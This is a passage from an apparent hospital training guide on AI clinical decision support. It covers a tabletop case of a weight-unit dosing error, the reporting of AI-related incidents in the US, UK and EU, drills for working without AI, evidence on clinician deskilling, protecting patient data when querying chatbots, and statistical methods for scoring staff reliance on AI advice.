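The group also has to look for missing warnings. If a doctor typed 120 mg of enoxaparin for the 70 kg woman without using a suggestion, the tool would give no warning because it would check the dose against a weight of 154 kg. That order would not appear in the list of suggestions, so the pharmacist has to search all orders since the update.

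Nurses had already given 12 of the 31 wrong doses and had not yet given 11. Prescribers had noticed that the other eight looked strange and corrected them before signing, but none had told anyone. The first report could have come on Tuesday morning, before the woman arrived. Hospitals could look for such early warnings by counting how often staff change a tool's suggestions, particularly after an update. Researchers seldom publish these counts. None of the 11 studies in *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (2026) reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI or overrode it.

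The pharmacist should start with patients who have received high-risk drugs, including those who have gone home or moved to another hospital. Before the restart, the owners should test the new version with weights in pounds, in kilograms and without a unit.

In a harder version, the tool makes the opposite error, reading 70 kg as 70 pounds and suggesting about 30 mg. The low dose doesn't cause bleeding, and the first sign of the error may be a clot that gets worse days later.

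### Why incident reports miss AI errors

Pennsylvania requires licensed healthcare facilities to report every event that harms a patient or could have (Ro, 2026, *Analysis of Serious Medication Error Events Reported to PA-PSRS in 2025*). Kepner and Jones counted 326,672 reports for 2025 (2026, *Patient Safety in Acute and Ambulatory Care in 2025*). Yet Taylor searched the state's database and found very few reports that listed AI as a cause (2025, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events*).

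AI had helped prevent or detect a problem in most of the sampled reports that mentioned it, for example by catching a finding on a scan that a person had missed. In the few harmful cases, AI misread an image, or a new program produced so many notifications that staff reportedly found an urgent one late.

The Patient Safety Authority suspects that the true number is higher. Staff may not know that a device uses AI, or may not mention it in the report. If a clinician follows a poor recommendation, the error may not be discovered until much later. In the tabletop case, the nurse could easily have reported a wrong weight, and a reviewer would have classified it as a typing error.

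Even safety specialists are often unsure whether they have encountered an AI error. ECRI, a US patient-safety nonprofit, surveyed 124 people, most of them leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision. The sample is too small to show how common such errors are nationally.

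Duke Health is adding a flag to its reporting system so that staff can mark an event as involving AI, and reviewers who understand AI help to investigate. MedStar Health has a similar option, which Ratwani calls "a weak solution" because staff may attribute the event to something other than the AI. It would be better to ask in every medication report which software suggested, checked or filtered the order. A nurse can often answer that without knowing whether the software uses AI.

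Missing alerts need a different method, because there is no output to question. *Nurse-Led Large Language Model Chatbot for Predicting and Preventing Complications* (2026), a trial protocol, counts it as a potential AI error if the system gives no high-risk alert in the 48 hours before a serious complication. A hospital could likewise review what its software showed before each serious event.

Fear of blame also keeps reports away, and TechTarget notes that ECRI blames overly complex reporting systems as well. A form should therefore ask the nurse for only a few facts and let the safety team add the rest. The finished report should contain:

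- the name and version of the software, and the date of its last update
- what data the tool received
- what it displayed, or that it displayed nothing
- what it should have displayed, and how staff know
- what each person did with the advice, and why
- what happened to the patient
- whether other patients had the same problem.

A useful report of the tabletop case would begin: "The AI dosing tool showed 154 kg for a patient who weighs 154 lb. It suggested 150 mg of enoxaparin, the doctor and pharmacist approved it, and she received one dose." A reviewer would learn almost nothing from "Wrong enoxaparin dose, weight error, corrected."

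Staff's reasons for following or rejecting the advice may also matter legally. Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part.

Reports cannot show how often AI harms patients, because nobody counts how often people use it safely. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite 266 US reports on devices with machine learning, of which 16% described harm and 4% described near misses. The share of near misses may be small only because staff seldom report them.

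### Where to report outside the hospital

**United States.** The reporting route depends on whether the tool is a medical device. If a device may have contributed to a death, the hospital must tell the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days. If it may have contributed to a serious injury, the hospital must tell the manufacturer within the same period. Staff can report other device problems voluntarily through MedWatch, the FDA's reporting programme. The mandatory rules don't cover decision support that is exempt from device regulation, so the FDA might never learn of a dangerous suggestion from such a tool.

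State rules may still apply. In Pennsylvania, for example, the Patient Safety Authority asks staff to write "AI" and the product's name in the report. ECRI also accepts confidential reports about any AI tool used in care, including near misses. It investigates them and tells the sender what it found.

**United Kingdom.** In England, staff record patient-safety events in the NHS's Learn from Patient Safety Events service. Problems with medical devices, including software, also go to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) through its Yellow Card scheme. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own centres for device incidents. Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have had at most 15 days to report a serious incident to the MHRA, so the hospital should tell the supplier immediately. An NHS hospital's clinical safety officer should also add the fault to the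 hazard log.

In the **European Union**, existing rules require the manufacturer of an AI medical device to report serious incidents to the national authority, normally within 15 days and sooner after a death. The hospital reports to the manufacturer, and some countries also require it to report to the authority.

The AI Act adds a second reporting route for high-risk systems. Article 73 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to notify the national market surveillance authority of serious incidents (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, 2025). Hospitals that use such a system will have to inform both the provider and the authority. The European Commission's page for its draft reporting template still lists August 2026 as the start date, but the EU has since postponed the high-risk rules to December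 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. For medical devices, most incidents that harm a patient's health will still go through the device route.

### Practising without the AI

Switching a tool off is safe only if staff can do the work without it. ECRI included poor planning for system outages in its 2026 list of health technology hazards. Without AI, the junior pharmacists in Shanghai took about twice as long to review a prescription. At that pace, a pharmacy that reviews 200 prescriptions in a shift would need four extra hours of pharmacist time.

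In a simple drill, a pharmacist, a doctor and a nurse work through ten fictional orders with a calculator and the usual drug reference, but no AI. Two orders give the patient's weight in pounds, and one patient needs a lower dose because of poor kidney function. The trainer records how long each order takes and how many doses are wrong. Staff should also practise finding the paper forms and the on-call pharmacist's phone number. If the team makes few mistakes but takes twice as long, the hospital needs a plan for extra staff more than it needs further training.

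The drill should use normal night-shift staffing, because a team that copes with three pharmacists on a Tuesday afternoon may not cope with one at 22:30.

### Whether clinicians lose skill

The best-known evidence that clinicians perform worse without AI after getting used to it comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using software in late 2021 to mark possible polyps. The centres then used the software on some days and not on others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

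Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

A before-and-after comparison cannot show that AI caused the fall, because other things changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The reason for the examination was also unknown for 37% of patients.

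Two other results make loss of skill a less certain explanation. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had previously achieved without it. That could happen if the later patients had fewer adenomas or if the doctors were rushed. The fall was concentrated among the five female doctors, whose rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. Among the 14 men it fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. The women had started with an unusually high rate, and such rates tend to move back towards the average.

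Later research is more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
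|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the AI, and neither group was significantly worse after losing it, but the trial could have missed a modest decline. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%. Some inexperienced doctors also did few procedures in the last phase, one only 14. The trial did not count smaller polyps.

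The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) describes another study in which Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years and found no decline in their detection without AI. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas improved further. The research team included developers of the AI system, which is a reason for some caution.

The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. If so, the risk would be greatest just after a tool is switched off, when staff still expect its help. A hospital could add a second check for high-risk work during the first few shifts, then remove it once unassisted results match those from before the tool was introduced. The hospital would need to have recorded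 those earlier results.

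## Protecting patient data in daily use and in training

Staff who ask an AI tool about a patient have to give it patient information, which may leave the hospital. A pharmacist who catches every wrong dose can still break privacy law by pasting a discharge summary into a free chatbot. Staff therefore need to practise deciding what to type as well as checking the answer.

### Five questions before pasting

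1. **Has the hospital approved this tool for patient data?** Approval for other work, such as writing rotas, does not count.
2. **Does a contract cover patient data?** It has to cover the exact version of the tool that staff are using.
3. **Does the AI need this much detail?** A question about a dose may need the patient's weight, but it never needs their name.
4. **Where does the supplier store the text, and for how long?**
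5. **Can the supplier use the text to train a model?**

A nurse cannot look up a contract in the middle of a shift, so the hospital should answer every question except the third in advance and show the answers next to the tool, for example "Approved for patient data. Use your hospital login. Keep web search off."

Whether clinicians may enter patient data into ChatGPT depends partly on the version they use. OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026) forbids customers to use its services with patient data unless they have signed a special agreement. That agreement does not cover the Free, Plus and Pro plans or ChatGPT Business, so paying for a personal subscription does not entitle a doctor to paste in a patient's record. The law firm Holland & Hart's *AI Chatbots and HIPAA* (2026) advises healthcare providers to confirm that they have a signed agreement for the product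 tier they use.

Even with an agreement, staff on Enterprise and Edu accounts may not use web search or the memory feature with patient data. Web search can send text to outside search companies. OpenAI keeps conversations for as long as the contract lasts unless a user deletes them or the hospital sets a shorter period. A separate guide covers ChatGPT for Healthcare, so the hospital should check which guide applies to its account.

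The guide also bars patient data from support requests, even in screenshots. Staff who report an AI error to OpenAI must therefore remove the patient's details from the copy they send, while the hospital keeps the full version as evidence.

### Staff who use unapproved tools

Surveys of AI use give only a rough idea of how often staff put patient data at risk. In a 2024 survey by Charlotte Blease and colleagues, 20% of 1,006 British general practitioners said they had used generative AI in clinical practice. That share has probably grown since, but it includes harmless uses and does not show how many doctors entered patients' details. *Beyond the Black Box* reports that Mayo's residents were using AI tools in clinical settings before they had any formal training.

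A hospital that runs its own anonymous survey should ask separately whether staff use unapproved tools and whether they have entered patient details into them. Someone who looks up a drug's side effects on a phone needs different advice from someone who pastes clinic letters into a chatbot. Network logs can show visits to chatbot sites from hospital computers, but not from phones using mobile data.

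### The rules in the United States

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main US health privacy law, protects information about a person's health, care or payments if it identifies them or could reasonably do so. An outside company that handles such information for a hospital is a "business associate". Before an AI supplier receives patient data, the hospital needs a business associate agreement, which limits what the supplier may do with the data.

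HIPAA does not restrict information that no longer identifies anyone. The US health department, HHS, describes two ways to reach that point:

- **Expert determination.** Someone with the right statistical knowledge concludes that the risk of identification is very small and documents why. HHS sets no numerical limit for "very small".
- **Safe harbor.** The hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, record numbers, most places smaller than a state and all dates about the patient except the year. Ages over 89 become "90 or older". The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining details could identify the patient.

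Hiring a statistician for one question about an antibiotic is impractical, so ward staff have to work from the safe-harbor list. Replacing a name with initials does not meet its requirements, which apply to free text as well as labelled fields.

A supplier may de-identify a hospital's records only if the agreement allows it, but HIPAA does not limit what happens to the records afterwards. A hospital could sign an agreement that protects patient data and still find that the supplier trains models on de-identified copies. Whoever negotiates the contract should check whether it allows de-identification.

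HHS changed the HIPAA Privacy Rule in November 2026 to make it easier for patients to see their records and for services to coordinate care. The changes take effect on 19 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, the US government's audit office. *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) reports a 15-day deadline for giving patients access to their records. The hospital's privacy officer should read the final text before anyone updates the training slides.

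HHS has also postponed its planned changes to the Security Rule, which governs how hospitals protect electronic records, from May 2026 to July 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026). The existing rule still applies, and Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the 43rd National HIPAA Summit* (2026) reports that the head of HHS's enforcement office wants organisations to apply it to AI as they would to any other technology.

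### The rules in the EU and the UK

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives health data extra protection. A hospital needs a legal basis for using the data and must meet one of several special conditions, such as needing the data to provide care. It must have a contract with any supplier that processes data on its behalf, use no more data than the task requires and assess the risks before starting high-risk processing. Extra rules apply if the data leave the EU. The UK has its own version of the GDPR with largely the same duties, and British clinicians owe patients a separate duty of confidentiality.

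The GDPR has no equivalent of the US safe-harbor list, so a query that meets that list could still contain personal data in Europe. Information is anonymous only if nobody could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use. A hospital that replaces a name with a code and keeps the key still holds personal data. The EU's highest court ruled in September 2025 that coded data might not be personal for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone, but this depends on the facts of each case, so staff should not try to decide it while typing a query.

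### Removing details from a medication query

This invented query concerns a patient from a town of 900 people:

"Ellen Marsh, born 14 March 1951, from Pine Hollow, came in on 1 December 2026 with a urinary infection. She has acute intermittent porphyria and a severe penicillin allergy. She weighs 58 kg, and her creatinine was 1.1 mg/dL on 30 November. Which antibiotic should she have?"

Acute intermittent porphyria is a rare inherited disease in which certain drugs can trigger dangerous attacks.

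| Step | Change | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Delete "Ellen Marsh" | The AI does not need her name |
| 2 | Replace her birth date with "75 years old" | Her age can affect the advice, but the exact date cannot |
| 3 | Delete "Pine Hollow" | She may be the only person there with porphyria |
| 4 | Delete the admission date, and replace the test date with "recent and stable" | The AI needs to know that the result is current, which the pharmacist first confirms in the record |
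| 5 | Keep the disease, allergy, weight and creatinine | Each could change the drug or the dose |

Stopping after the first step would leave her easy to identify. HHS cites an estimate that more than half of US residents have a unique combination of birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code. In a town of 900, another woman is unlikely to share her birth date. Only about 0.04% of US residents have a unique combination of birth year, sex and the first three digits of the ZIP code.

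The finished query reads: "A 75-year-old woman has a urinary infection, acute intermittent porphyria and a severe penicillin allergy. She weighs 58 kg. Her creatinine was recently measured at 1.1 mg/dL and is stable. Which antibiotics are suitable, and which should she avoid?"

The stripped query contains none of the obvious identifiers on the US list, but the disease could still identify Ellen Marsh. HHS gives the example of an unusually large multiple birth that the news media covered. If a local newspaper had written about Marsh's porphyria, the hospital could not treat the query as de-identified. The pharmacist's account can also reveal the hospital through its email or network address, which partly restores the location that step 3 removed. Stripping a query lowers the risk, but a public chatbot is still not an approved tool.

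A cautious pharmacist might go further and ask only, "Which antibiotic suits a woman with a urinary infection?" The AI could reasonably suggest nitrofurantoin, a common choice. Under British prescribing guidance, people with acute porphyria should not take it. If the woman has this condition, leaving it out to protect her privacy would put her health at risk.

Changing the clinical facts is no better, because a false weight or creatinine could lead to the wrong dose. Experts who prepare data for statistics sometimes alter values slightly, which does little harm to an average. HHS, for example, shows a table with each age shifted by up to two years. For a dosing question, the pharmacist can calculate her creatinine clearance, about 40 mL/min by the Cockcroft-Gault formula, and give that figure in place of her weight and creatinine.

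If the tool is not approved for patient data, the pharmacist can ask about the disease without describing the patient: "Which antibiotics for urinary infections are unsafe in acute intermittent porphyria?" The pharmacist then has to allow for the patient's allergy and kidney function, and confirm the answer in a trusted reference.

The example works well as a ten-minute exercise in pairs. One person removes identifying details from the query, and the other checks for anything that could still identify the patient and for any missing fact that could change the advice.

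### A drill for a record pasted into a public chatbot

At 15:10 on Tuesday 1 December 2026, a nurse sees a doctor paste a patient's discharge summary into a free chatbot on a personal phone. It includes the patient's name, birth date and diagnosis. The trainer should use an invented summary and a printed picture of the chat, so that the drill does not cause a breach of its own. The group then works out what to do:

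1. **Stop.** The doctor closes the chat without typing anything more. If anyone has already acted on the chatbot's advice, they also start the clinical response to a possible AI error.
2. **Save what the investigation needs.** The doctor notes the time, the product and plan, the account, what the summary contained and whether the chat has a sharing link. Any screenshot goes straight into the privacy officer's secure system, and not into a group chat or email.
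3. **Tell the privacy officer the same day.** In the EU and the UK, this is usually the data protection officer. The nurse should report it too if the doctor hesitates.
4. **Delete with the privacy officer's agreement.** The doctor deletes the conversation, the uploaded file, any sharing link and anything the chatbot saved to memory, and turns off the use of chats for training. The hospital then asks the supplier to confirm that it has deleted its copies.

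The doctor should not delete the chat first, even to protect the patient, because the hospital may then be unable to tell which details the doctor disclosed. Morgan Lewis also warns that deleting data can raise questions about a duty to preserve evidence for litigation. The privacy officer should still decide within hours whether to delete the chat, because a sharing link could expose the record to more people. Deleting it from the phone may also leave a copy on the supplier's servers.

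Under US law, the time limit starts when anyone in the workforce other than the person responsible for the breach knows about it (eCFR, *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information*, 2009). In the drill, that is when the nurse sees the phone. If the nurse waits until Friday to mention it, the hospital loses three days.

The group next decides whether this legally counts as a breach. HHS's *Breach Notification Rule* lists three exceptions, including cases in which the recipient could not have kept the information. That is hard to argue when a chatbot has saved the conversation. The law otherwise presumes a breach unless the hospital can show a low probability that someone has compromised the data. It has to consider at least four things:

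- **What the data reveal.** The summary names the patient and gives a diagnosis.
- **Who received them.** The company has no agreement with the hospital.
- **Whether anyone acquired or viewed them.** The company's servers received the text, but nobody knows whether a person read it.
- **What has reduced the risk.** The doctor has deleted the chat, but the supplier has not yet confirmed that it has done the same.

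On these facts, the hospital would struggle to show a low probability. It may also skip the assessment and notify the patient.

| Place | Whom the hospital must tell | Latest time in this case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The patient | 30 January 2027, but sooner if reasonably possible |
| United States | HHS | 1 March 2027, because fewer than 500 people are affected |
| EU and UK | The data protection authority, unless a risk to the patient is unlikely | 15:10 on Friday 4 December |
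| EU and UK | The patient, if the risk is high | Without undue delay |

US states can set shorter limits than federal law does. California, for example, gives licensed hospitals 15 business days. If the doctor had pasted in a spreadsheet of 600 patients from one state, the hospital would have to notify HHS at the same time as the patients and tell the news media. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to extend the 72-hour limit to 96 hours and require reports only for high-risk breaches. An EU hospital should use 72 hours in its drills until such a change applies.

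Trainers should be honest about discipline in the debriefing. They cannot promise that nobody will face consequences, because HHS requires hospitals to train staff in breach procedures and to apply appropriate sanctions to those who do not follow them. The hospital can still decide and announce that it will treat someone who reports a mistake within the hour very differently from someone who hides it.

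### Data that the training produces

Trainers should invent cases whenever they can, starting from a type of error rather than a real patient. If a trainer takes a memorable recent patient and changes only the name, staff on the ward may still recognise the case. The Mayo workshop let residents use any chatbot, but a hospital would do better to have staff practise on its approved tool, so that they get into the habit of using it at work.

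Real cases are worth the extra work when the trainer needs examples of what a local tool misses. US hospitals may generally use records to train their own staff without asking the patient, but they should include only the information needed for the exercise. To share a case outside the hospital, they must de-identify it or get the patient's written permission. An EU or UK hospital should ask its data protection officer before reusing a record.

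Trainers may need little patient data. In the Shanghai prescription study, Liu and colleagues kept seven fields: age, sex, diagnosis, drug, dose, route and frequency. A US hospital using the same fields would have to make one change. The oldest patient was 95, and the safe harbor requires ages of 90 and above to be recorded as "90 or older". Trainers should also remove staff names. The safe harbor does not require this, but a pharmacist who made the original mistake should not be named on a slide.

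Recordings of simulations show staff members' faces and capture their voices, and a recording made on a working ward can also show a real patient's name on a whiteboard. Before filming, the trainer should tell participants who will see the recording and when it will be deleted. It is sensible to delete it at the end of the debriefing unless the participants agree to another use.

Hospitals also need to decide how to handle individual staff scores. HIPAA does not cover a hospital's employment records, but in the EU and the UK the scores are personal data, and staff can ask for a copy. Reporting only group results may not conceal individual scores when the group is small. If three pharmacists work nights and the report gives a night-shift average, colleagues may guess whose score lowered it.

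The Mayo team could not match residents' answers from before and after the workshop because the answers were completely anonymous. Random participant numbers would solve this. HHS lets hospitals attach a code to de-identified patient records if they keep the key private and do not derive the code from the patient's details. Trainers can apply the same principle to staff codes, which rules out using birthdays or payroll numbers to make them.

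### Running the model inside the hospital

A hospital can avoid sending data to an AI supplier by running a model on its own servers, as the Shanghai hospital did. It used Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model that Alibaba developed and lets anyone download. The model ran entirely offline, so the prescriptions never left the hospital's network.

The researchers gave the offline model package inserts instead of commercial drug references, which contain more information but needed licences and an outside connection. With the inserts, the model made false statements about 10 of the 213 prescriptions (4.7%), compared with 42 (19.7%) without them. Someone also has to keep the 583 drug entries up to date, or the model will give outdated advice.

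Keeping data inside the hospital does not stop staff from misusing it. An employee could ask the model about a neighbour's prescriptions, and the server's logs may become another copy of the patient record. The hospital needs individual logins, access limited to staff who treat the patient, a record of who asked what, and a date for deleting old queries. A contract can assign some of this work to an outside supplier, but if the hospital runs the model locally, its own IT department has to do all of it, including security updates.

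A local model makes most sense for a narrow, frequent task such as prescription screening, if the hospital has the IT staff to maintain it. A small clinic without such staff is probably safer using a supplier's tool under a suitable contract.

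## Scoring a drill and judging whether training worked

A drill leaves a record of which advice each participant accepted, changed or stopped. To score it fairly, a hospital has to look at responses to correct advice as well as wrong advice. A few cases show little about how well any one person checks advice. To find out whether a course worked, the hospital has to compare people who have taken it with people who have not.

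### What surveys measure

A participant who ticks "I can spot AI errors" on a questionnaire is reporting a belief about their own skill. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 16 AI literacy scales, only three of which asked people to perform a task.

People's reports of how much they rely on AI only loosely match their behavior. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on the AI more followed its advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.425, so their answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it (0.425 squared).

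Confidence can also change while accuracy stays the same. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, studied 22 endoscopists who judged videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. When the doctors lost the AI's help, their confidence fell but their accuracy did not. In the 31 cases where a doctor was right without the AI and wrong with it, average confidence rose from 2.8 to 3.8 on a scale from 0 to 9, though chance could explain the rise.

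Trust ratings are somewhat more useful, because trust affects how people respond to advice. In an experiment in *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors made a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then gave a final answer. When the AI was wrong and disagreed with them, they switched to its diagnosis 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. But doctors with low trust rejected 68% of correct AI diagnoses that differed from their own, while the others rejected 40%. A course that lowers trust could therefore lead doctors to accept less wrong advice but reject more correct advice, and a trust survey would not measure whether patients were better off.

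### Why counting caught errors is not enough

When a drill's score is the share of planted errors each person catches, a pharmacist can get 100% by rejecting every order. Peh and colleagues therefore warn that such a score "rewards suspicion".

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, four of them medical. When people disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer 80% of the time if they were right, and 66% of the time if they were wrong and the AI was right. Much of the 80% therefore seems to have come from a general reluctance to change their minds rather than from careful checking.

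Training can create a similar illusion. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, describes a dispute about short courses on recognising fake news. Two analyses found that the courses had made people more sceptical of all news, but no better at telling true stories from false ones. Supporters of the courses replied with data from 33 experiments, which they found showed that people did get better at this. Both sides needed records of how people judged true stories to make their case.

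### Two reliance rates

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two scores for a test in which the participant answers, sees the AI's advice and then answers again. It is hard to raise both scores by accepting all the advice or rejecting all of it.

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and correct AI advice in which the person switches to the advice.
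- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases with a correct first answer and wrong AI advice in which the person keeps that answer.

Someone who always follows the AI scores 100% for AI reliance and 0% for self-reliance. Someone who never follows it scores the reverse.

In this invented example, a pharmacist reviews 60 orders:

| First answer | AI advice | Cases | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
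| Right | Right | 32 | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | 12 | 9 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 0 |

The pharmacist's relative AI reliance is 9 of 12 (75%), and their relative self-reliance is 6 of 10 (60%). Their overall accuracy rises from 42 of 60 (70%) to 47 of 60 (78%), but the increase doesn't show the four correct answers they gave up. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports the same pattern in a radiography experiment with students, whose accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points overall with AI feedback but fell by 9.6 points when the AI was wrong.

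Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the person and the AI agree from the start, because nobody can tell whether the advice affected the final answer.

A hospital should report the two rates separately, because a combined score can rise even when staff are no better at overriding wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference that chance could explain.

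The method needs a lot of cases. The CORA study's 736 decisions included only 171 that counted towards AI reliance and 48 that counted towards self-reliance. Participants also have to answer before they see the advice, which may not happen at work. Alternatively, they can do the same cases with and without the AI, at least four weeks apart, as the radiologists did in the 2025 experiment with brain scans.

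Hospitals have few published scores to compare their own with. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used novices as participants.

### Why ten planted errors cannot support a pass mark

The pharmacist's 60% for self-reliance is a rough estimate because it comes from only ten cases. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a percentage, is:

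(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the score (0.6), n is the number of cases (10) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 31% to 83%, so the pharmacist might give up most of their correct answers when the AI is wrong, or might keep five out of six.

Suppose the hospital sets a pass mark of 8 out of 10. A pharmacist who keeps 80% of their correct answers in the long run would fail about one attempt in three. One who keeps 60% would pass about one attempt in six.

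A perfect score on a short drill proves little. Someone who catches 10 out of 10 errors could still have a long-run miss rate of up to 26%, according to a formula that Peh and colleagues use for repeated tests of an AI. To rule out a miss rate above 5%, the person would have to catch 59 errors in a row. The cases also need to vary, because performance on one task only weakly predicts performance on another. A pharmacist who catches ten kidney-related dose errors may still miss a drug interaction.

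Group results are more reliable. If 20 pharmacists each face ten such cases and keep the correct answer in 120 of the 200, the 95% confidence interval is about 53% to 67%. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because each pharmacist's decisions tend to be similar, but the result is precise enough to show that the group needs more practice.

Some hospitals may still want an individual pass mark, for example before someone works with a chemotherapy tool. Those hospitals should test people on many varied cases over several sessions. To set the mark, experienced colleagues can estimate, for each case, the chance that a barely competent person would get it right. They then average the estimates for each case and add up the averages. Peh and colleagues, who are developing a commercial test of AI skills, would require people to leave correct content alone as well as catch errors, and would not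 let good work elsewhere cancel out a critical mistake. So far they have tried the test's grading rules only on simulated candidates.

### Separating skill from suspicion

Another way to score a drill is to use signal detection theory, which separately measures how well people tell good advice from bad and how readily they reject advice in general.

Imagine that every recommendation makes a physician more or less suspicious. Unsafe recommendations usually cause more suspicion than safe ones, but there is some overlap. The physician stops any recommendation that causes more than a certain amount. If they lower this threshold, they catch more unsafe advice but also stop more safe advice. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average suspicion caused by unsafe advice and by safe advice, in standard deviations:

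d′ = z(share of unsafe advice stopped) − z(share of safe advice stopped)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, which any spreadsheet can do. In the Imperial simulation, physicians stopped 83% of unsafe advice and 29% of safe advice. These percentages convert to 0.95 and −0.55, so d′ is about 1.5.

A d′ of zero would mean that physicians stopped safe and unsafe advice equally often. With a d′ of 1.5, a physician comparing one unsafe recommendation with one safe one would find the unsafe one more suspicious about 86% of the time. That is useful but far from perfect, even though the simulation used extreme doses. The figure describes the group rather than individual physicians, because each physician saw only two unsafe recommendations.

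Using the 92% from the abstract by Festor and colleagues would wrongly raise d′ to about 2.0, because the 92% includes requests for senior help and the 29% does not.

The table compares the Imperial result with three invented groups:

| Physicians | Unsafe advice stopped | Safe advice stopped | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperial simulation | 83% | 29% | 1.5 |
| Reluctant to stop advice | 60% | 11% | 1.5 |
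| Quick to stop advice | 93% | 50% | 1.5 |
| Better at telling them apart | 93% | 29% | 2.0 |

Suppose physicians stop 83% of unsafe advice and 29% of safe advice before a course, and 93% of unsafe advice after it. They have become better at recognising unsafe advice if they still stop 29% of safe advice, but only more suspicious if they now stop 50% of it.

The formula does not work when someone stops all or none of the wrong recommendations, or all or none of the correct ones, because the position on the curve is then infinite. The usual solution is to add 0.5 to the number stopped and 1 to the total. In a 15-case drill with three planted errors, a pharmacist who stops all three gets 3.5 out of 4, and if they stop none of the 12 correct recommendations, their d′ is 2.9. Missing one error would reduce it to 2.1, so a short drill cannot rank individuals by d′ either.

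AI advice can change how much evidence people need to make a judgment without changing their accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Accuracy and d′ were similar with and without AI recommendations, but people who received recommendations needed less evidence to say the theme was there. Those who knew more about the task were just as affected. Similarly, a clinic could see the same number of mistakes after introducing AI but a different mix of missed problems and false alarms.

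The best threshold depends on how common errors are and how harmful each kind of mistake is. If 1% of advice is unsafe, a threshold halfway between the two averages makes sense only if missing an unsafe dose is as bad as about 99 needless stops. That could be reasonable for a potentially fatal overdose, but hardly for a tablet given at the wrong time of day. Before it sees the drill results, the hospital should decide how many needless stops it will accept.

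### When the person and the AI make the same mistake

In the example with 60 orders, the pharmacist and the AI were both wrong on six. A patient could be harmed in any of those cases, but neither reliance rate includes them.

Such shared mistakes can outnumber the cases in which AI misleads someone. In Roser and colleagues' study, the AI was wrong in 154 of the 1,034 classified decisions. In 20 of those, a doctor who had been right without the AI was wrong with it, and in another 79, the doctor was wrong both with and without it. By these counts, relative self-reliance was a respectable 71% (50 of 70), yet the final diagnosis was wrong in 99 of the 154 cases (64%).

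A signal detection analysis has the same gap if it includes only disagreements, as the one by Berger and colleagues does. The Imperial figures cover all the unsafe advice, so a physician who agreed with an unsafe dose counts as having failed to stop it.

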